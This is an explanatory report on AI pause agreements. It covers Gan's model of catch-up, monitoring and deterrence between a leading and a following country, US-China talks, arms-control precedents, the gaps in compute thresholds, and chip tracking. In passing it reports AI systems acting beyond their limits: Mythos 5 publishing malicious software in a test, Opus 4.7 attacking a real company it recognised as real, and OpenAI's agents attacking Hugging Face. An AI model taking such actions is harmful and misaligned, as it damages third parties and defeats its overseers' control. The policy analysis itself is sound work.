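F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. Both are measured on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's own research starts at speed a and accelerates as its research capacity grows (at rate γ) and as better models help with the work (φ). The last term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower, for example through published papers or staff who change jobs. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower takes the lead.

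Because of diffusion, a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead would suggest. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds a steady 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month. The follower starts at 16.7 points a month, a speed at which it would draw level in six months. By the time the gap has halved, its speed has fallen to about 10 points a month, and near the end it is close to 3.4 because there is little left to copy. Catching up takes 12 months. For a gap G and a constant research speed, the formula is:

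T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose a diffusion rate that fits them.

If the figures are roughly right, the leader has some room to stop alone, which weakens the race argument. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of global catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. But these results assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale also ends the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. If both programmes run to completion, the leader's pause lowers the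 risk only from 99% to 94%. All these percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgment that unpaced development by the leader alone has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

In this scenario, a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months is overtaken. If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but one might resume in secret. The other then has a limited time, called the response window, to find out and restart. Gan sets the leader's window equal to the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting.

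The time a follower needs to catch up by cheating shrinks as the pause goes on, even though both countries' models stay the same. Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months. One that waits a year needs 8.61 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.74. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a secret programme would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

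Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. A cheater that escapes detection gets 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Honest cooperation yields 2.5, so a cheater gains nothing on average if its chance of being caught is at least 32%. When monitoring produces an average of m findings a month, the chance of catching a cheater within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383.

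Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation yields only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the shortest catch-up time at which monitoring can work, 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9, after which effective monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds. If monitoring reduced payoffs by half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarted.

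Deterrence here means only that cheating brings no gain on average. A country that cheats has a 68% chance of getting away with it, and a defence ministry might not accept that risk. For a 90% chance of catching a cheater within 12 months, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, which would cost more than three times the value Gan assigns to cooperation.

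### What the dates depend on

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the monitoring cost is illustrative too. Month 18.9 is therefore an example, not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing which changes matter:

| Change to Gan's main example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
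| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | Month 10.8 |
| The follower does more of its own research and copies less (41% of initial progress) | Month 2.5 |
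| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |

An agreement is harder between countries that are more alike. A follower with as much compute as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

Cooperation can fail if the danger is too high or too low. If governments believed the scenario's own figure of an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather stay paused than join one, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it at first. As safety research made a race more survivable, the leader's threat to restart would become more believable, and cooperation would work from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If unpaced development had a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, cooperation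 would be worth too little to justify the monitoring after the first few days.

Some of Gan's assumptions are probably too pessimistic. Gan assumes that a cheating follower runs its entire normal research programme in secret, which would be difficult with inspectors in its main data centers. If it could hide only a tenth of its chips, its own research would run at about a third of the usual speed, and the simpler formula above gives a catch-up time of more than 19 months instead of 12. In this model, the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would keep it from shrinking.

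Other generous assumptions are that monitoring never produces a false alarm and that its cost covers only resources, not the military secrets a country might reveal to inspectors. Being overtaken may also matter less than it does in the game. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats for the whole 36 months passes the halted leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could do something valuable with a temporary lead, such as carry out cyberattacks.

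### Rules that slow only the leader

Governments can also slow their own companies without stopping them, but this could increase the danger if a rival does not slow down. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on the risk of catastrophe and a rule that makes researchers use a model from some months earlier. The second rule resembles Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

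When the follower is left out, the risk ceiling lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68%. When the follower is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the older-model rule raises it to 87%. Both policies slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower, which does less safety work, then nearly catches up, so two countries are running very dangerous systems at once.

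A fixed limit that applies from the beginning does better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%. The other two rules do harm only on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. When both programmes run to completion, the risk is 99% in a race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the older-model rule, so neither rule makes much difference.

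The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Halving diffusion, Gan's stand-in for protecting algorithms, adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, the stand-in for restricting chips, adds 1.3 months. This is an argument for better security at the leading companies, although Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost or how easily a government could achieve it.

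### Plan A

Gan's main test case is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published a scenario with dire outcomes from AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group's new plan would slow research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and estimates that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action.

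*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They declare their computing capacity and stop new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. The two countries pause again in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

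Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let each country take its time without fearing that the other is cutting corners. Outside scientists could also spot dangerous training methods. But publishing algorithms would help the follower catch up, and the plan deliberately lets companies in several countries reach similar levels. In Gan's model, equal rivals have no response window unless a cheater must build a substantial lead before it matters. If that lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation holds until month 12.4, whereas the pause in Plan A lasts 60 months.

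Plan A tries to solve this by letting each country destroy the other's chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two methods. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers. Or they could build the centers in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. A country that broke the deal would lose much of its computing capacity. But a government might use a kill switch during an unrelated crisis, and a secret data center wouldn't have one. According to the short summary, a pause can't stop every covert project, and the risk grows the longer the pause lasts.

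### The size of the American lead

Public evidence roughly supports Gan's six-month lag. Epoch AI calculated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. That estimate is old by the standards of the field, and it leaves out the stronger models that American companies, and perhaps Chinese ones, haven't released.

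Gan's assumption about compute looks much less realistic if the follower is China. In the main example, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the capacity in Epoch AI's data on large AI clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. If Chinese researchers use their chips about as well as Americans do, China is close to the case in which cooperation holds only until month 2.5.

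Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His evidence was that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they are allowed to buy. That is weak evidence, since companies might also order few H200s if Chinese chips had become good enough or if Beijing wanted them to buy at home.

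### Responses to the September call

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

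The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Two days later the Global Times published Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), in which Chinese experts said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. Such articles don't settle what Beijing would accept in private negotiations, but they show why it is difficult to combine a slowdown with chip restrictions. In Gan's model, the follower takes longer to catch up if its chips are restricted and less time if only the leader slows down, so American officials have a reason to want both measures together. A Chinese official may see a pause during which the United States also cuts off chips as a way to make China's disadvantage permanent. The MIRI draft avoids this objection,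 but Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead, which makes it harder to win support for it in Washington.

Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump thought a slowdown would benefit China. Trump and the Global Times each described the proposal as a scheme to help the other's country.

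European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao. Few frontier models come from Europe, so the United States and China could begin a pause without it. But controlling chip production would require the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI dialogue. Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, a treaty banning superintelligence would need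 its own definition of the term.

Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said in November that the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements didn't explain who would staff the two countries' incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

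On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers. Three days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. This builds on a November 2024 agreement about AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests as a starting point for broader military talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

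These agreements could help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. But neither government has offered to declare its chips, limit training or admit inspectors, and a country that secretly broke a pause would be unlikely to report itself through the incident channel. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that pacing requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Gan's payoffs support this, since both countries gain from an agreement they can check. But a president who calls the danger a hoax will see little benefit in paying to verify an agreement.

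### Missiles, ozone and chips

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons without trusting each other. Under the 1991 START treaty, they exchanged data on missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites could often see and inspectors could count. A 1989 American assessment of START verification, which Gan cites, distinguished between gathering information, judging whether any cheating mattered and having time to respond. Each side could keep 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, so a few hidden missiles wouldn't have changed the balance much. A single hidden data center might matter far more if it produced a decisively better model.

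Verification sometimes took years to arrange. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, partly because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country's scientists measured a test at the other's site. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* presents this experiment as a model for AI. Amodo wants governments to be able to check narrow claims without seeing a model's weights, for instance that a group of chips is only running finished models. The company builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in promoting this approach, but the history supports its argument for starting work on verification before there is a treaty.

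AI data centers resemble biological laboratories more than missile silos, because the same equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program for nearly two decades.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country complied. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and governments had to report production, imports and exports. Members couldn't trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so joining was usually the better choice, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. AI chips also come from a few companies, and a treaty could restrict their sale in the same way. But refrigerator makers could switch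 to other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, whereas a country that gives up stronger AI has no equivalent substitute.

Ozone-depleting chemicals also leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell after a government crackdown. Detection took around six years, which was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly. Training a model releases no distinctive gas, and two years into the pause Gan describes, a violation would have to be detected within six months.

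## Why compute thresholds miss what they are meant to catch

Inspectors can't detect a violation until a law or treaty defines one. Most of the bills and draft treaties define it with a compute threshold. A useful threshold has to separate dangerous training runs from harmless ones. Officials also have to be able to apply it before a run starts, using a quantity that both they and the company can measure.

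Compute is easy to measure in advance. A company that has reserved 100,000 H100s for 29 days knows roughly, before it switches them on, how many operations it will perform. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that scaling laws, the regular relationship between compute, data and pretraining loss, let regulators estimate how strong the resulting model would be. The largest runs were also so expensive that rules based on compute affected a few rich companies and not ordinary users.

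President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the best-known threshold, 10^26 operations. No known model had been trained with that much compute, so the threshold marked the next generation of models. Nobody derived it from a dangerous ability. It could separate dangerous training runs from harmless ones only as long as more compute reliably produced a more capable model.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

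Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by working out how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to equal AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The paper covered only a few heavily funded tasks and left open whether others would show the same trend.

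Language models are harder to compare over time, because a test that distinguishes one year's models is often too easy for the next year's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many of the models had taken several of the same tests, software can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores and compare models that never took the same test.

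Ho and colleagues then relate capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The number k is the gain from additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. One year of better methods therefore reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of

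e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very rough. The first two Llama generations give factors of about five and four, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, for reasons Ho and colleagues could not explain. The full range is from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. Because test scores depend partly on inference compute, some of the measured gain may come from models that reason for longer, not from more efficient training.

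Suppose a developer needs 10^26 FLOP today to train a model that can guide an amateur through growing a virus. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, in two years the same ability will need about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, one thirty-sixth as much. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in 80 days. Renting them would cost just under $4 million, compared with $139 million for the original run, and they would draw about 1.5 megawatts instead of 150.

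| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 7.9 years |
| 1.7× (image recognition) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.7 years |
| 3× (the estimate MIRI's drafters cite) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 320 days |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 80 days |
| 20× (their Llama 3.1 estimate) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 7 days |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to train a model with this ability would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 15 months and below MIRI's limit of 10^24 after about two years and seven months. Stronger models would exist by then, and governments might have used them to prepare defences, but the virus would be just as dangerous.

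### Frontier models below 10^26

The most widely used threshold, 10^26 FLOP, already misses part of the frontier. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than that, according to Kaplan, and some of these advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and says outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion, quotes Kaplan's remark that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26 and relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

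Some of Anthropic's models probably did exceed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the same discussion, guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP and that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If he is right, the threshold would have covered Mythos 5, which published malicious software during a test, but not Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company after recognising that the company was real.

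The Review Office and Hawley–Blumenthal bills both set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models could have gone on sale without the tests these bills require. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is slightly more robust because a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above that threshold. Anthropic is therefore probably still covered, but the law requires a published report only for new models above the threshold.

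In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An earlier version would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers responded to opponents' objections by removing that power, excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The state's technology department can recommend new definitions from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

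The choice matters outside California because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 covers more of Anthropic's models, though Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many also fell below it.

backslashN considers Kaplan's figures very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, for example, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers expected, so a pause could not last as long.

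Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic trained Fable 5 with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods cut the requirement to a third, training a comparable model would still take 10^26 FLOP. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but even on these numbers the compute needed for a model like Fable 5 would now be right at the threshold, and another year of progress would bring it well below.

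### Which operations to count

A regulator also has to decide what belongs in the compute total. Pretraining used to account for nearly all of it, but developers have since put more focus on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that this shift and the arrival of reasoning models roughly coincided with faster progress. The best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years it studied as over the two before. Anthropic's figures show how much reinforcement learning can add. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test conditions varied between models, so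 small differences in score may mean little.

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and later modifications as well as the original run. This closes the most obvious loophole, because a law that counted only pretraining would give developers a reason to shift work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could create alignment and safety risks. But it also makes the threshold harder to apply in advance. A company might pretrain a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, release it and keep improving it with reinforcement learning. The total would pass the 10^26 threshold months after release, when customers were already using the model.

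Chip time is only a rough guide to the number of operations. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. An official who knew only how many chips a company had used and for how long could therefore misjudge the total by a factor of two or more.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking the company's count, since they have overestimated Claude's compute. Cloud providers could at least report how many chip-hours a customer had used. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers.

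If a compute threshold counted inference as well as training, every popular chatbot would eventually exceed it. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a one-trillion-parameter model that writes a trillion tokens a day for its customers performs 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day and reaches 10^26 after 50 days of ordinary use. But leaving inference out would ignore the abilities a model gains from working longer on each answer.

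Developers can also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. Suppose a teacher with one trillion parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP, generates one trillion tokens of worked answers, and a company uses them to train a student with 100 billion parameters.

| What the regulator counts | Total for the student | Share of a 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
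| The student's own training | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6% |
| Also the writing of the answers | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6% |
| Also the teacher's training | 1.03 × 10^26 | 103% |

The first total leaves out most of the compute behind the student's abilities. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of efficiency. But under the third total, any university that trained a small model on a few thousand chatbot answers would count as a frontier developer, and it could not know how much compute the teacher had used.

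California's earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, dealt with a similar problem in fine-tuning. It would have counted a modified version of a covered model as a new one only if the extra training exceeded a compute threshold set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million. At $2 per chip per hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The cost limit would have spared universities and small firms, but it would also have let someone make fairly large changes to a powerful model without new duties, and larger ones as chips became cheaper.

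Caputo anticipated much of this in January 2025. The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative compute used for" a model's training, and Caputo thought regulators would have to stretch these words to cover reasoning models. The Act also regulates "models", although the danger may come from a system or agent built around one. Caputo expected pretraining to hit a limit, because leading models already used about 15 trillion of the world's estimated 300 trillion tokens. So far it has not. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The legal difficulty remains, because better methods and later training can make a model more capable without adding much to its official compute total.

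Caputo proposes requiring more transparency and also monitoring data, inference compute and new algorithms. Officials would understand more of what makes a model capable, but they would still need a rule for deciding which companies or models to examine.

### Lower and adjustable thresholds

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Can officials apply it before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
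| Lower compute threshold | More of today's efficient models | Models that need still less compute later | Yes |
| Adjustable threshold | Efficient models, if updates keep up | Recent or secret improvements | Yes |
| Capability tests | Dangerous abilities, however the developer produced them | Abilities that testers fail to bring out; models nobody submits | Only by testing an earlier model |
| Company size or research spending | All models from large developers | Small companies, thieves and people who modify published models | Yes |
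| Limit on compute for capability research | Experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining | Gains from better methods; companies outside the scheme | Yes, for known companies |

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered more of the 2026 Claude models, and officials could still apply it before training. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, about 15 months of improvement would offset a tenfold cut. A lower threshold also covers more harmless models. In their 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. They relied on public estimates of training compute, which may be too high for other companies as well as Anthropic.

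A legislature could instead let an agency adjust the threshold. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model every year. The agency would have needed a good measure of efficiency, but the range that Ho and colleagues found could justify anything from leaving the threshold at 10^26 after one year to lowering it to 2 × 10^24. Companies would probably challenge whatever the agency chose. Its updates would also be late, because officials can estimate efficiency only from models they know about, and a developer may already be using a better method internally.

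Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But this threshold rises as the largest runs grow, while the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability falls. It would suit a regulator interested in the newest abilities better than one trying to keep an existing ability from spreading.

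A limit based on pretraining loss, like the one Pachocki proposed, would account for better methods, and developers can forecast loss before a full run. But it would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. It would also be hard to apply across the industry, because companies measure loss on different collections of text and a regulator couldn't compare their figures directly.

### Capability tests

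A test of what the model can do, such as the virus trial with volunteers, does not depend on how many operations its training took, so it would catch an efficient or distilled model as readily as one trained with far more compute. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, some developers already specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards.

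A general capability score would be a poor legal trigger, so a law needs tests of particular abilities. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. Ten points on an index may represent a large improvement in one part of the scale and a small one in another. Two models with the same score can also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding test, and lower on a test that used images, than their overall scores predicted. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would care about the coding result.

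The main drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists. A regulator could test the developer's previous model and require approval for the next training run if that model came close to a dangerous level. This would work fairly well for a company that improves its models in small steps, but it would give no warning about a newcomer or a run that produced a sudden jump in capability.

### Rules based on the company

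Revenue and research spending are easy to check in advance, and they don't change when a company finds a better algorithm. A rule based on them can cover every model a large developer trains, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several signs of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or revenue, more than 500 AI staff, and training above 10^26 operations or an adjusted threshold.

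A smaller company could still do frontier work while keeping its spending and each of its runs below the measure's limits. With a research budget of $450 million, it could rent enough chips for four runs of 7 × 10^25 FLOP a year and have about $60 million left. A rule based on company size would also miss a criminal group that stole a model's weights. It would cover much harmless work at large companies, such as training a small translation model, unless the duties depended on the model as well.

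A law that covers the right company may still miss serious events because of its other thresholds. California officials said the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

A newer approach covers everything a company does with its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log its workloads in chip-hours and classify them as capability research or something else. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of chip-hours going to capability research from 66% to 20%. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments on new methods would all count towards the limit, so a company would gain nothing by moving work from one to another.

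This limit would also weaken as algorithms improved. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% would leave the company with about 30% of its previous research compute. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, it would make up the difference in eight months, although progress would probably slow because researchers would have fewer chips to test their ideas. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to keep limiting it even if per-model thresholds work badly.

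Lawmakers could also regulate a specific activity. In November 2026 California officials recommended that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They also recommended baseline standards for AI companies of every size. A cap on self-improvement would apply however little compute the successor needed, but officials would have to judge how much of the work people were still doing. Anthropic already publishes an estimate of the share of its research done by AI, but another developer might calculate that share differently.

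Most proposals combine several triggers, and their coverage depends on whether a company must meet all of them or only one. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) analysed a measure that would cover a company only if it was large enough and controlled a system above a capability level set by a new commission. A small company with a dangerous model would be exempt. If either condition were enough, the law would cover that company, but only once someone had tested the model. Before training, a new group with 1,000 rented H100s would have too little compute and money to meet the thresholds and no earlier model to test, so officials would have to find out about it another way.

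## Finding undeclared chips

Officials could look for the chips themselves. A cloud company knows who is renting 1,000 H100s from it, but a group that owned its chips and told nobody about them would leave much less evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

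- Keep chips in monitored facilities from breaking the rules.
- Track every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility.
- Find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Owners would declare most existing chips when the agreement began. If governments then tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search only for undeclared chips made before the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a measure stops working. As better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, an agreement has to cover smaller facilities, and a measure that works today may fail. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Inspectors inside a known data center can check each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. Governments can halt chip production at a handful of factories. But a small hidden facility is harder to find than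 a large one because it uses less power, employs fewer people and resembles many more ordinary buildings.

The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how one country would check another's enforcement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no untracked chips, which would be particularly hard if some of its military sites might contain them.

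### Tracking chips from the factory

AI chip production has other bottlenecks besides ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's processor factories. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processors with data. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit.

Inspectors at these plants could check the companies' figures against one another. Suppose each finished chip needs six stacks of memory, and a packaging plant receives 600,000 stacks but reports only 90,000 chips. It should have 60,000 stacks left. If they are missing, the plant may have made another 10,000 chips without reporting them.

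Officials would then follow each chip through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten also propose banning nearly all transfers outside the system and stopping production at any factory that inspectors can't track. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible. A more likely problem is a government refusing to allow inspections of a known factory. China makes its own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, so the system would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

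*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) makes chip tracking part of a larger scheme called the Compute Pause Button, which would stop training runs above a set limit by restricting access to computing power. Governments would monitor the trade in chipmaking tools, register chip production and sales, record who holds each chip and make cloud companies check their customers' identities. They would also cap production and exports, and require chips with built-in limits. The paper compares the scheme to income tax, where a law defines what people owe, employers withhold money in advance and auditors look for evasion afterwards. By the same reasoning, a chip registry would need audits to check that what people declare is true.

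One of the built-in limits, offline licensing, could work even on chips that nobody had found. It makes a chip slow down or stop after a set number of operations until its owner obtains a new licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues thought engineers could develop a version within a year and add it to existing chips through a firmware update, although a well-funded owner might tamper with it. Rahman (2026) is less optimistic in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* because many chips already in use lack the firmware it needs. An owner hiding chips would also have no reason to install the update.

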